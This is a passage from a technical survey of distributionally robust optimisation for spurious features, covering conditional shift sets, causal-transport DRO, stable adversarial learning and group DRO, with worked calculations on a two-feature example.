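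Regression works in the same way. Let m(x) = E[Y|X = x] be the training average of the outcome at each input. Hold the inputs and the noise fixed, and let the adversary add a shift d(x) to that average, with ‖d‖ ≤ e, where ‖d‖² is the average of d(X)². Under squared loss the risk of a predictor f is

$$\text{noise variance} + \|m+d-f\|^2 .$$

By the triangle inequality, ‖m + d − f‖ is at most ‖m − f‖ + e. The adversary reaches this bound by pushing the outcome directly away from the prediction, so

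$$\sup_{\|d\|\le e}\ \text{risk}(f) \;=\; \text{noise variance} + \big(\|m-f\|+e\big)^2 .$$

The minimum is at f = m, the predictor that ERM also finds with unlimited data and an unrestricted model. Increasing e worsens the guarantee but does not change the predictor. If m depends on a spurious feature, the robust predictor depends on it to the same degree.

The same result holds for any set of shifts that contains −d whenever it contains d. For a given d, the larger of ‖m − f + d‖² and ‖m − f − d‖² is at least their average, which is ‖m − f‖² + ‖d‖². The predictor f = m makes the first term zero, so no other predictor has a lower worst case.

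This result applies even to a set that seems to target the spurious feature. Suppose the adversary may add only multiples of S to the average outcome, d = tS, with |t| up to some limit. The set is symmetric, so f = m remains optimal. The analyst has named the feature whose influence may change, but this is a weaker assumption than requiring C's link to the label to stay fixed. C and S are correlated in training, so with P(X) unchanged, adding tS to the average outcome also changes the covariance between C and Y by 0.48t.

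### When the robust prediction does move

The argument fails if the adversary can shift outcomes further in one direction than the other. If the shift at each input can range from −a(x) to b(x), the best prediction is m(x) + (b(x) − a(x))/2, the midpoint of the possible averages. An analyst who believes that S can only become less reliable can build this belief into the set, and if the allowed shift is large enough, the classifier will follow C instead of S. To do this, the analyst must know in advance which feature is suspect.

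Predictions also move when outcomes are skewed and the bound applies to likelihood ratios. Sahoo and colleagues give an example with two inputs. At x = 0 the outcome is 4 with probability 2/3 and −4 otherwise, and at x = 1 it is 10 or −10 with the same probabilities. The training averages are 1.33 and 3.33. Selection bias may have exaggerated the share of positive outcomes, so a cautious analyst would shrink both predictions towards zero. The conditional method does this, and both predictions reach zero at Γ = 1.5. Joint DRO at the same Γ leaves the prediction at x = 0 unchanged and cuts the one at x = 1 to 1.0, which reverses their order. This happens because the errors at x = 1 are larger, so the joint adversary concentrates all the shift it is allowed there.

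Shrinkage has a similar effect on probability forecasts in the two-feature example. Under squared loss, the best forecast is the permitted probability closest to 50%. When C and S disagree, the forecast reaches 50% at Γ = 1.625. When they agree, it favours their common value until Γ = 18.5, although that value is right only 31% of the time at test. Once the set is large enough to contain the test version of P(Y|X), the forecast is 50% for every input, so the model has stopped relying on C as well as S.

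Restricted model classes are a more mixed case. With the ball ‖d‖ ≤ e, the worst-case risk always rises with ‖m − f‖, so the best member of any class is the one that ERM would choose. If the adversary can instead move the average by up to e at every input separately, the worst-case risk is

$$\text{noise variance} + \mathbb{E}\big[(|m(X)-f(X)|+e)^2\big],$$

which adds a penalty on the average absolute gap between m and f. A linear model that can't match m everywhere may then settle on a different compromise. That compromise also depends on how common each input is. For this reason Sahoo and colleagues weight the training examples by the target distribution of inputs when they fit a restricted model, which they can do only if they know or can estimate that distribution. A changed compromise may rely less on a spurious feature or more, and nothing in the ambiguity set favours less.

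### Choosing which distributions stay fixed

Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, let the analyst choose which part of the distribution can change. The analyst sorts the variables, including the label, into three sets: immutable variables Z, mutable variables W and the remaining variables V. The joint distribution factors as

$$P(Z)\,P(W\mid Z)\,P(V\mid W,Z),$$

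and only the middle factor can change. The adversary selects a subpopulation containing a share α of the people at every value of Z, so the distribution of Z stays the same. With μ(W, Z) for the average loss given W and Z, the worst-case loss is

$$\inf_{\eta(\cdot)}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\big(\mu(W,Z)-\eta(Z)\big)_+ + \eta(Z)\Big].$$

Several of the earlier adversaries are special cases. With no immutable variables, W = X gives covariate-only DRO and W = (X, Y) gives joint DRO in its tail-average form. With Z = X and W = Y, the adversary can change only the outcomes.

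The method evaluates a model that has already been trained. It splits the data into folds and, for each fold, uses the other folds to estimate μ and the cut-off η. It then marks the examples with μ above η as the worst subpopulation and uses their observed losses to correct for errors in the estimate of μ. Subbaswamy and colleagues prove that the error in the estimated worst-case loss shrinks at the usual rate of N^(−1/2), even if μ and η are estimated with flexible machine-learning models whose estimates converge more slowly. They also derive confidence intervals, which widen as α gets smaller.

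An analyst can use such estimates to compare two models. In the two-feature example, which model has the lower worst-case error depends on what the analyst holds fixed. Each cell gives the worst-case error of the S-follower, then that of the C-follower.

| Share α | C, S and Y may all change | Only Y may change, given C and S | Only S may change, given C and Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% / 20% | 10% / 20% | 10% / 20% |
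| 0.5 | 20% / 40% | 20% / 30% | 20% / 20% |
| 0.2 | 50% / 100% | 36% / 36% | 50% / 20% |
| 1/9 | 90% / 100% | 44% / 44% | 90% / 20% |

The C-follower performs best only in the last column, where the joint distribution of C and Y cannot change, so its error is at most 20% however strong the adversary becomes. In the other columns, the adversary can attack C as easily as S.

Subbaswamy and colleagues tested their method on a sepsis diagnosis model developed with records of about 279,000 emergency visits to one hospital. Doctors there had ordered a particular laboratory test for 11% of patients, compared with 23% at a second hospital with a similar patient population. The researchers held demographics and disease status fixed and let the adversary change who received the test. When α was 0.39, the worst subpopulation had a 23% ordering rate, and the model's estimated accuracy on it was close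 to its actual accuracy at the second hospital. The researchers needed the second hospital's ordering rate to choose α, and one pair of hospitals can't show how often such estimates will be accurate. Still, the evaluation used a real change in how a feature depends on the label.

### Noisy labels and implausible shifts

A common objection to unrestricted sets is that they let the adversary concentrate on noise. Suppose 5% of the training labels are wrong and a classifier gets every correctly labelled example right. At α = 0.05, joint DRO evaluates this classifier only on the mislabelled examples, so its worst-case error is 100%. A model that memorised the wrong labels would score better. Hu and colleagues' result about steeper losses supports the objection, and they suspect that sensitivity to outliers explains joint DRO's poor results in their experiments. Sahoo and colleagues also suspect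 that their joint version gave most weight to cases that no model could predict well. Robust statistics tries to limit the influence of outliers, and Kuhn and colleagues note that optimising for the best distribution in an ambiguity set, instead of the worst, recovers many of its estimators.

Fixing P(X) doesn't solve the problem, because the adversary can still raise the share of wrong labels at each input. Fixing the label distribution helps more. In the sepsis test, the adversary couldn't make any diagnosis more common within a demographic group, so it couldn't construct a population made up of misdiagnosed patients.

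Even then, a subpopulation can be implausible. Thams and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated version of the laboratory-test problem, in which doctors test 73% of sick patients and 27% of healthy ones. The adversary chooses the worst conditional subpopulation, with disease status immutable and test orders mutable. For any subpopulation share below 27%, the worst case is a hospital that tests every healthy patient and no sick ones. Even a moderate-sounding share such as 20% therefore allows behaviour that no real hospital would show.

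Their alternative is a parametric robustness set. The analyst picks the mechanism that may change and describes the change with a few parameters. For test orders O, age and disease status Y, the new log-odds of a test are

$$\text{old log-odds} + \delta_0(1-Y) + \delta_1 Y .$$

Here δ₀ changes how often healthy patients are tested and δ₁ changes how often sick patients are tested. Limiting their size keeps the shift realistic. Everything else, including how test results depend on disease, stays as it was in training. The analyst can discuss the limits with doctors and adjust them until the worst case looks believable. More generally, the method works for any mechanism in the exponential family, which includes every distribution of a binary or categorical variable.

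Finding the worst δ exactly is hard, so Thams and colleagues approximate the loss near δ = 0. If the log-odds of a binary variable W given Z all move by δ, then

$$\mathbb{E}_\delta[\ell] \approx \mathbb{E}[\ell] + \delta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,W\mid Z)\big] + \tfrac{\delta^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{cov}(\ell,\,(W-\mathbb{E}[W\mid Z])^2\mid Z)\big].$$

Training data are enough to estimate both covariances. With several parameters, the approximation is still quadratic, and standard algorithms can quickly find its maximum within a ball. The approximation becomes less reliable as the shift grows.

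They tried this on a classifier that predicts gender from synthetic faces, with 31 parameters controlling how attributes such as baldness and lipstick depend on gender, age and one another. Within a radius of 2, the shifts they found lowered accuracy from 91.2% to 87.4% on average. When they searched with reweighted data instead, they found weaker shifts, which lowered accuracy only to 88.9%, and the search took about 200 times as long. In one typical case, the shift raised the share of older women who were bald from 4.7% to 10.9%, which suggests that the classifier was using baldness as a cue for gender.

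In the two-feature example, the analyst could fix C's link to the label and let only the log-odds that S matches Y change. These log-odds are 2.20 in training. If they can fall by more than 0.81, S may become less reliable than C, and the C-follower has the lower worst-case error. The set can therefore rank the two predictors correctly without including the actual reversal, a fall of 4.39.

Thams and colleagues' method requires data on every variable in the mechanisms that may change. Like Subbaswamy and colleagues' method, it evaluates models but doesn't train them. It can vary how often a face has a given attribute, but it doesn't directly extend to changes in how faces with that attribute look. Thams and colleagues also warn that the worst-case loss can be falsely reassuring if the analyst leaves an important change out of the set.

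## Causal transport and what the adversary may know

The adversaries in the previous two sections mostly reweight examples that already exist. A transport adversary moves examples, so it can flip a spurious feature without changing the label. How much damage it can do depends partly on what it knows when it moves the features. If it can see the label, it can pick the cases where the move will hurt most. Causal-transport DRO removes this knowledge by allowing only causal couplings.

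### Moving the input before seeing the outcome

A causal coupling amounts to two moves in a fixed order. The adversary chooses the new input X after seeing only the original input X̂, then chooses the new outcome Y after seeing the original outcome Ŷ as well. If neither choice is random, Yang and colleagues write the plan as

$$(\hat X,\hat Y)\ \mapsto\ \big(T_1(\hat X),\ T_2(\hat X,\hat Y)\big).$$

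The causal transport distance is the cost of the cheapest plan of this kind:

$$C_p(\hat P,P) = \inf_{\gamma\ \text{causal}} \big(\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\|X-\hat X\|^p + \|Y-\hat Y\|^p\big]\big)^{1/p}.$$

The causal transport distance is never smaller than the Wasserstein distance with the same costs, because the causality constraint leaves fewer transport plans to choose from. A causal-transport ball therefore lies inside the Wasserstein ball of the same radius.

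Yang and colleagues illustrate what the restriction excludes with an example in which every training input is x = 0 and the outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Plotted with the outcome on the vertical axis, the data form a vertical line segment. Without the restriction, the adversary can tilt this segment very slightly by moving examples with high outcomes a little farther sideways than examples with low ones. Each point barely moves, so the Wasserstein distance between the original and tilted data is close to zero. But each input now corresponds to exactly one outcome, whereas before the tilt the input carried no information about the outcome.

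Under a causal coupling, however, the adversary must choose a point on the tilted segment without knowing the outcome, then move the outcome to match. For p = 1, the average transport cost approaches 1/3 as the tilt shrinks, so a small causal-transport ball excludes the tilted segment.

A second illustration uses a picture of a cat, where the input is a pixel's position and the outcome is one of its three colour channels. Moving the cat to a new pose shifts all the channels together, which a causal coupling permits. Moving only the red channel produces a ghostly image that no camera would take. At a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels, the Wasserstein distances from the original to the new pose and the ghostly image were 2.43 and 0.68, respectively. The corresponding causal transport distances were 2.54 and 7.49.

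### Where the average goes in the dual

The difference between the two adversaries is easiest to see when each pays a price λ per unit of transport cost instead of having a fixed budget. For ordinary transport, the penalised worst-case loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\hat X,\hat Y)}\Big[\sup_{x,\,y}\big\{\ell(f(x),y)-\lambda\|y-\hat Y\|^p-\lambda\|x-\hat X\|^p\big\}\Big].$$

For causal transport it is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat X}\Big[\sup_{x}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\hat Y\mid\hat X}\Big[\sup_{y}\big\{\ell(f(x),y)-\lambda\|y-\hat Y\|^p\big\}\Big]-\lambda\|x-\hat X\|^p\Big\}\Big].$$

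In the ordinary version, the adversary chooses a separate destination x for every pair of input and outcome. In the causal version, it chooses x using the input alone, so the choice must work well on average over that input's outcomes. It then adjusts each outcome. An average of maxima is at least as large as the maximum of an average, so the causal worst case is never higher than the ordinary one.

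Yang and colleagues proved that adding λρᵖ to the causal expression and minimising over λ ≥ 0 gives the exact worst-case loss over a ball of radius ρ. At the optimum, the adversary moves an input if the gain in average loss per unit of transport cost exceeds λ.

The proof also shows the form of the worst-case distribution. Suppose the data contain several outcomes for each observed input. In the causal worst case, all the outcomes for one input move to the same new input and keep their original probabilities, though each outcome may also shift individually. At most one such group splits between two new inputs, to use up the last of the budget. Under ordinary transport, the outcomes in a group can move to different inputs, so each new input may have only one outcome.

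These differences disappear if every observed input has exactly one outcome. The conditional average is then over a single value, so the two formulas are the same. Every coupling from such a dataset is causal, because the input determines the outcome in the data. Duchi and colleagues found a similar problem with covariate-only DRO, which reduced to joint DRO when each input had only one observed loss. This is a serious limitation for images, since two photographs are almost never identical. For the causal restriction to have any effect, an analyst would first have to group similar inputs or otherwise estimate the distribution of outcomes at each input.

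### Decision rules and their performance

Yang and colleagues developed the method for decisions such as how much stock to order, where f maps features to a decision. They had a practical reason to prefer transport to a KL ball, whose adversary can only reweight the observed pairs. If every observed input is different, the robust rule for a KL ball makes the best decision for the one outcome recorded at each of those inputs and is unconstrained at all other inputs, whatever the radius or sample size.

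For several losses, they show that finding the best affine rule f(x) = Bᵀx + a is a convex problem. The simplest case has a loss that is linear in the decision, outcomes that the adversary can't move, and p = 1. The robust objective is then

$$\text{average training loss} + \rho\,\max_k \|B\beta_k\|_*,$$

where βₖ is the average gradient of the loss at the k-th observed input and ‖·‖∗ is the dual norm. If the decision is a portfolio, the gradient is minus the vector of asset returns. The penalty therefore depends on the average returns in each context. With ordinary transport it would depend on the most extreme individual return, which may be mostly noise.

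The analyst can also optimise over all rules if the decision is a single number, the loss is convex in it and p = 1. They first solve a finite problem that covers only the observed inputs. For a new input, each observed input then gives an interval of acceptable decisions. These intervals always overlap, and any decision in the overlap is optimal. A simple choice is the one that minimises the steepest slope between the new point and the observed ones. The construction can fail in two dimensions, because the acceptable regions may have no point in common.

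Yang and colleagues simulated stock ordering with demand that depended on 100 features. Causal and ordinary transport gave the same costs when each input had one recorded demand, as the theory predicts. The causal version had its largest advantage with 3 or 10 demands per input, especially when running out of stock cost more than ordering too much. The advantage mostly faded with 30 or 100. The researchers suggest that the ordinary worst case distorts the conditional distribution less when the same input has many outcomes.

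They also used 145 weeks of records from a meal delivery company. The causal method performed well across all nine combinations of cost ratio and planning period. Some forest-based methods had lower median costs in some cases, but their costs varied much more. The comparison did not include ordinary transport, so we can't tell from it how much the causal restriction contributed.

The most relevant experiment involved a conditional shift. The task was to choose a portfolio of ten assets using five contextual features, and the test returns included a new component that depended on those features. The causal method had lower costs than ordinary transport, most clearly when the shift was large and the data covered many contexts. The experiment did not test whether the method relies on a core feature rather than a spurious one, because the new component involved all five features and left none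 with a stable link to returns.

Zhang and Wang address a different weakness, which is that the worst-case distribution in these methods consists of isolated points even if real demand varies continuously. Their method, Causal Sinkhorn DRO, adds an entropy term to the cost of a causal coupling, with a weight ε. The order of choices in the dual stays the same, but a soft maximum replaces each supremum. Maximising a function g over a perturbation ξ becomes

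$$\lambda\epsilon\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\exp\big(g(\xi)/(\lambda\epsilon)\big)\big],$$

where ξ is a random perturbation that is usually small. The adversary now spreads each input over a range of destinations and favours those with a higher average loss. For the decision rule, Zhang and Wang use a "soft regression forest", a smooth version of a set of decision trees that a gradient method can train. They report superior performance on simulated and real data, and their applications are stock ordering, inventory substitution and portfolio selection. Smoothing doesn't help when each input has only one outcome, because the two soft maxima then merge into one and the causal restriction again has no effect.

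Published tests of causal-transport DRO have focused mostly on problems like these, and there appears to be no direct test on a spurious-feature benchmark such as Colored MNIST. The method's effect on a spurious feature can still be calculated in simple cases.

### What a linear model loses when S moves

Take a linear predictor f with coefficient b on the spurious feature S. The adversary may add a movement Δ to S, with an average squared size of at most v, but it can't change anything else. Under squared loss, the risk becomes

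$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-f(X)-b\Delta)^2\big].$$

Suppose that f equals m, where m(x) = E[Y|X = x] as before, and that the noise variance is s². An adversary who sees the labels knows each prediction error and can move S so as to enlarge every one of them. An adversary who sees only the inputs can't, because at any given input the errors average out to zero and a movement that enlarges some of them shrinks others. The worst-case risks are

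$$\text{sees labels: } (s+|b|\sqrt v)^2, \qquad \text{sees only inputs: } s^2+b^2v.$$

With s = 1 and b = √v = 0.5, these are 1.5625 and 1.0625. The label-aware formula is a special case of a result in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro, 2026). The paper shows that, for a 2-Wasserstein ball with fixed outcomes, the worst-case risk is the square of the sum of two terms, the root-mean-square training error and the radius times the dual norm of the coefficients. When only S can move, that norm is |b|.

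For small budgets the gap is even more striking. Let δ = √v. The label-aware risk rises by about 2s|b|δ, which is proportional to δ, while the label-blind risk rises by only b²δ². Jiang and Obłój (2024), in *Sensitivity of causal distributionally robust optimization*, explain this pattern in a more general setting. They study sequences X₁, …, X_N that unfold over time, and their causal couplings stop the adversary from looking ahead. If g is the loss, its worst-case average over a small ball of radius δ is the original average plus Υδ, up to smaller terms. For p = 2 and a cost that charges for each coordinate separately,

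$$\Upsilon = \Big(\mathbb{E}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\mathbb{E}[\partial_n g\mid X_1,\dots,X_n]\big|^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

At each step, the formula averages the gradient over everything the adversary has not yet seen, then squares the average. Jiang and Obłój's version penalises changes in the increments between steps. They credit the version given here to independent work by Bartl and Wiesel.

In the linear case, the gradient of the loss with respect to S is −2b times the prediction error. This gradient averages to zero given the inputs, so Υ = 0 for the label-blind adversary. Without the averaging step, Υ = 2s|b|, which matches the label-aware risk. If the adversary may also move outcomes at the same transport cost, Υ becomes 2s for the label-blind adversary and 2s√(1+b²) for the label-aware one. The label-blind value doesn't depend on b, so a small ball puts no first-order penalty on using S.

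Jiang and Obłój also analyse an adversary who must keep prices a martingale, meaning that the expected next price, given the history, equals the current price. Models of asset prices often have to meet this condition. It stops the adversary from pushing prices in a direction that could be predicted one step earlier. For p = 2, their formula therefore subtracts the predictable part of each averaged gradient, which makes the loss less sensitive to the adversary.

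### When robust training drops S

These calculations hold the predictor at f = m. If f differs from m, the errors have a predictable part, which even a label-blind adversary can enlarge. Its worst-case risk is then

$$s^2+\big(\|m-f\|+|b|\sqrt v\big)^2.$$

The two-feature example shows what this does to training. Treat the label as a number to forecast, and let the adversary move S to any value, not just +1 or −1. The best forecast for the training distribution is m = 0.28 C + 0.67 S. Suppose the analyst lowers the weight on S from 0.67 to b and refits the weight on C. The distance ‖m − f‖ grows to 0.88 × (0.67 − b), where 0.88 is the standard deviation of the part of S that C doesn't predict. The term inside the brackets is therefore

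$$0.88\times 0.67 + b\,(\sqrt v-0.88),$$

which is a straight line in b. While √v is below 0.88, it pays to leave the full weight on S. Above 0.88 it pays to remove S altogether, and the forecast becomes 0.6 C.

Under a label-aware adversary, the weight on S shrinks more gradually, starting as soon as the budget is positive and reaching zero when √v = 0.64.

Either adversary can thus make the model drop the spurious feature S, which the symmetric conditional sets in the previous section could not do. Those sets let the adversary shift the average outcome, and it could make the same shifts against every predictor. Moving S harms only predictors that use S, so dropping S avoids that harm.

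### Flipping S in the two-feature example

The result is the same for classification. Suppose the adversary flips S on a share q of cases and leaves C and Y unchanged. The classifier that follows C stays at 80% accuracy whatever q is, while the one that follows S starts at 90% and loses accuracy at a rate that depends on what the adversary knows.

| What the adversary sees | S-follower's accuracy | Share q at which it drops to 80% |
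|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels | 0.9 − q | 0.100 |
| Inputs only | 0.9 − 0.946q | 0.106 |
| Nothing (random flips) | 0.9 − 0.8q | 0.125 |

An adversary who sees the labels flips S only where it is right, so every flip creates a mistake. An adversary who sees only the inputs does best to flip S where it agrees with C. S is right in 97.3% of those cases, so a few of the flips correct a mistake. The formula in that row holds up to q = 0.74, when S has been flipped in every case where it agreed with C. If the flips are random, 10% of them correct a mistake.

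The three thresholds are close together, so hiding the labels changes little here. They are far below the 80% needed for the full reversal, so this set can also favour the C-follower without containing the test distribution.

The result depends much more on which other variables the adversary can flip. A causal coupling lets it choose outcomes after seeing everything, and each flipped label can turn a correct prediction into a mistake. Flipping the labels of a share r of cases therefore lowers both classifiers' accuracy by r, as long as both still have correct predictions left, so the S-follower keeps its lead of 10 percentage points.

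Suppose flipping S, C or Y costs the same, as under the unweighted cost that Yang and colleagues use. With a budget that covers a share t of cases, the adversary can lower the S-follower's accuracy to 0.9 − t and the C-follower's to 0.8 − t by flipping labels alone. The S-follower stays ahead until the C-follower's accuracy reaches zero. Making label flips more expensive changes this. If they cost twice as much as flips of S, and C cannot be flipped, the C-follower overtakes the S-follower against a label-blind adversary once the budget covers flips of S in 22.4% of cases.

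For causal-transport DRO to remove a spurious feature, the cost must therefore make S cheap to move and keep C and the label expensive.

### Learning which features should be cheap to move

An analyst may not know which features are spurious. Stable Adversarial Learning, a method from Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Learning with Stable Adversarial Training*, tries to learn the costs from data collected in several environments. It gives each feature a weight wⱼ of at least 1 and uses the transport cost

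$$\sum_j w_j^2\,(x_j-\hat x_j)^2,$$

with an infinite cost for changing a label. A high weight protects a feature's relation to the label, and a weight of 1 exposes the feature to attack. The couplings are ordinary ones, so this adversary sees the labels.

Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the algorithm holds the weights fixed, moves the inputs to raise the penalised loss, and updates the model on the moved inputs. In the second, it adjusts the weights to lower the average loss across the training environments plus a multiple of the largest difference in loss between any two environments. If the model relies on a feature whose link to the label varies, its loss will usually differ between environments, so the second step favours weights that leave that feature easy to perturb.

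Liu and colleagues use linear regression to show why the weights matter. An unweighted Wasserstein ball penalises all the coefficients, so a large enough radius shrinks them all to zero. With the weighted cost, the penalty on a coefficient falls as that feature's weight rises. If the radius grows and the weights on the stable features grow fast enough, the coefficients on unstable features go to zero while those on stable features approach their ordinary least-squares values.

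A simulation with one stable and one unstable feature followed this pattern. The unstable feature was positively linked to the outcome in 180 training examples and slightly negatively linked in another 20. As the radius grew, ordinary Wasserstein training shrank both coefficients. Stable Adversarial Learning reduced the unstable coefficient and left the stable one almost unchanged.

In a classification task with selection bias, raising the radius from 0.01 to 10 cut the accuracy of ordinary Wasserstein training from 76.5% to 36.1%. Its average confidence fell to 50.4%, close to equal odds for both classes. Over the same range, the accuracy of Stable Adversarial Learning rose from 79.9% to 82.4%.

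Liu and colleagues also simulated features that are effects of the outcome, like S in the two-feature example. With five stable and five unstable features, the errors in the last test environment were:

| Method | First training environment | Last test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.281 | 0.824 |
| Ordinary Wasserstein DRO | 0.282 | 1.165 |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| Stable Adversarial Learning | 0.324 | 0.458 |

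Ordinary Wasserstein training did worse than ERM, even though it was supposed to provide robustness. Stable Adversarial Learning was somewhat less accurate in training but had the lowest error after the shift. This test is useful because it violates the method's stated assumption that unstable features don't help predict the average outcome once the stable ones are known. Here the unstable features carried extra information because they reflected the noise in the outcome itself.

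The evidence from real data is less direct. Liu and colleagues trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919 and predicted the prices of houses built up to 2015. Their method had the lowest average error and the least variation between periods, although it did somewhat worse than two of the alternatives on the oldest houses. When predicting income, it also made fewer mistakes than the other methods in most demographic groups. They did not establish which features were spurious in either dataset, so the gains may have other sources.

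The method also needs training environments in which S matches the label at different rates. If S matched the label 90% of the time in every environment, a model that followed S would have the same error rate in each, and the algorithm could not detect that S was unstable.

### Using a graph or equations to restrict movement

A causal coupling uses only the order "inputs, then outcome". This order suits demand forecasting, but it is backwards in the two-feature example, where the label produces both features. An adversary that follows the real causal order should be able to use the label when moving S.

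Ehyaei and colleagues credit graph-based transport to Cheridito and Eckstein, who let each variable's movement depend on its direct causes, before and after they move, but not on unrelated variables. In the two-feature example, this allows the adversary to flip S wherever it matches the label, which a causal coupling forbids. The adversary cannot flip S wherever it matches C, because C is not a cause of S, although a causal coupling permits this. Both restrictions are called "causal", even though one can permit an attack that the other forbids.

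A graph shows which variables affect which, but not by how much. Ehyaei and colleagues point out that a graph-based ambiguity set can therefore contain unrealistic distributions when one variable barely affects another. Their method keeps the equations fixed and varies the noise. The analyst works out the noise behind each observation, lets the adversary move it, and feeds the result back through the equations. The method requires invertible equations and assumes that there are no hidden common causes. Ehyaei and colleagues focus on models in which each variable equals a function of its causes plus noise. They also propose a relaxed version that replaces the strict constraint with a penalty, which makes the transport problem easier to solve.

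In the two-feature example, where C := Y·N₁ and S := Y·N₂, flipping N₂ where it equals +1 flips S exactly where S matches the label. The adversary can therefore make the label-aware attack, and the S-follower falls behind once q exceeds 0.100.

If the adversary flips Y and leaves the noise alone, the equations flip C and S as well, and both classifiers keep their accuracy. To change the label without changing the features, the adversary must also flip N₁ and N₂. Keeping the equations therefore removes the easy attack on labels that protected the S-follower under causal transport.

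If N₁ and N₂ have the same transport cost, the adversary can still flip N₁, which lowers the C-follower's accuracy to 0.8 − q and the S-follower's to 0.9 − q. Ehyaei and colleagues' framework allows a separate cost for each noise term, so an analyst who knows that the mechanism involving N₂ is the one likely to change can assign a high cost to N₁ and a low cost to N₂.

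## Groups and sources that vary the link between label and feature

An analyst who suspects that a particular feature is spurious can also design the ambiguity set around it without transport costs or structural equations. In group DRO, as in Hu and colleagues' structured version of joint DRO, the adversary can change only how common each group of examples is. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) uses one group for each combination of label and spurious attribute. Its Waterbirds dataset places photographs of birds on new backgrounds, so that most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. Bird type and background give four groups, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land.

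### Letting the group shares vary

Suppose there are K groups, and let P_k be the distribution of inputs and labels in group k. The ambiguity set contains every mixture of the groups:

$$\mathcal{U}=\Big\{\sum_{k=1}^{K} q_k P_k \;:\; q_k\ge 0,\ \sum_k q_k=1\Big\}.$$

The expected loss is linear in the shares q_k, so the adversary does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest loss. The problem becomes

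$$\min_f\ \max_{k}\ \mathbb{E}_{P_k}\big[\ell(f(X),Y)\big].$$

Changing the group shares changes P(Y|X). If waterbirds on land become common and landbirds on land become rare, a land background becomes evidence for a waterbird. But the adversary can't change what waterbirds on land look like. The analyst lets only the frequency of each label with each background vary, and fixes the distribution of everything else given the label and background.

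In the two-feature example, the groups are the four combinations of the label Y and the spurious feature S. The core feature C matches the label 80% of the time in each of them. Let r be the share of cases in which S matches the label, and suppose r is the same for both labels and the labels are equally common. The log-odds of Y = +1 are then

$$\ln 4\cdot C+\ln\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot S,$$

so the adversary controls the weight on S but not the weight on C. Less even group shares can add a constant, but they also leave the weight on C alone.

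The S-follower is wrong on every example where S doesn't match the label, so its worst-group error is 100%. The C-follower's error is 20% in every group. No classifier can have a lower worst-group error, because S carries no information about the label when all four groups are equally common. Group DRO therefore selects the C-follower, whereas ERM selects the S-follower.

This reversal depends on the choice of groups:

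| Groups defined by | Worst-group error, S-follower | Worst-group error, C-follower |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ERM) | 10% | 20% |
| Label | 10% | 20% |
| S | 10% | 20% |
| Label and S | 100% | 20% |
| Label and C | 10% | 100% |

Grouping by label and C makes the core feature look unreliable and does not test the spurious one. Choosing the groups therefore means assuming which feature is spurious.

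### Training against the worst group

Sagawa and colleagues train the model and the adversary together. The algorithm keeps a weight q_k for each group and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a group k at random, with equal chances, and draw one example from it.
2. Compute the loss ℓ on that example and multiply q_k by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they sum to 1.
4. Update the model's parameters with a gradient step on the example, multiplied by q_k:

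$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_k\,\nabla_\theta\ell.$$

Groups with high losses gain weight, so they influence the model more. An earlier algorithm switched to the worst group at every step, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable in some settings. Their version changes the weights gradually and takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training. If the loss is convex, the worst-group loss of the average of the first T models approaches the lowest possible value at a rate of 1/√T, but the loss is not convex for neural networks.

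They tested it on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. The task in CelebA is to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and gender is the spurious attribute because few of the men are blond. MultiNLI contains pairs of sentences, and negation words are a spurious sign that the two contradict each other. The table gives accuracy on the worst group. The middle column shows results for a simpler alternative that samples every group equally often and minimises the average loss.

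| Dataset | ERM | Equal group shares | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points relative to ERM. It also needed strong regularisation or early stopping, because when a network fits every training example perfectly, no group has a higher loss for the adversary to upweight.

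On the two image datasets, training on equal group shares achieved most of the gain without an adversary. Ordinary training on equal shares also picks C in the two-feature example. Much of the benefit therefore comes from knowing the groups. But fixed weights have limits, and on MultiNLI equal sampling did worse than ERM because it overemphasised the rarest group. Sagawa and colleagues prove that some fixed weighting reproduces the group DRO solution if the problem is convex, but finding it requires solving the group DRO problem first. If the loss is non-convex, there may be no such weighting. In their example with two data points, the robust solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, while minimising any weighted average of the losses gives a worst-case loss of 1.0.

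### When nobody has recorded the groups

Group DRO requires the spurious attribute of every training example, which can be expensive to collect. One response is to infer the groups from a model's mistakes. In *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) train a classifier and then split each class into an "easy" branch for the examples it got right and a "hard" branch for the rest. The network learns to predict the branch as well as the class, and the split can be repeated. At test time, the predicted branch gives both a class and a guess at the hidden group.

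The method assumes that a network learns the spurious attribute first. Suppose the attribute matches the label in a share ρ of cases, and the first model's prediction departs from the attribute in a share ε of cases. Then the proportion of the model's errors that come from minority groups is

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}{\varepsilon\rho+(1-\varepsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

For ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02 this is 72%, although minority groups make up 5% of the population. In the experiments, 82% of the landbirds on water and 73% of the blond men ended up in hard branches. Garg and colleagues report worst-group accuracy that matches or approaches that of the best existing methods.

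In the two-feature example, a first model that follows S errs exactly when S and the label disagree, so the inferred groups are the right ones. But if the first model followed the core feature C, it would err when C and the label disagree. Training against those groups would favour S, as in the last row of the table of groupings.

### Extrapolating beyond the training sources

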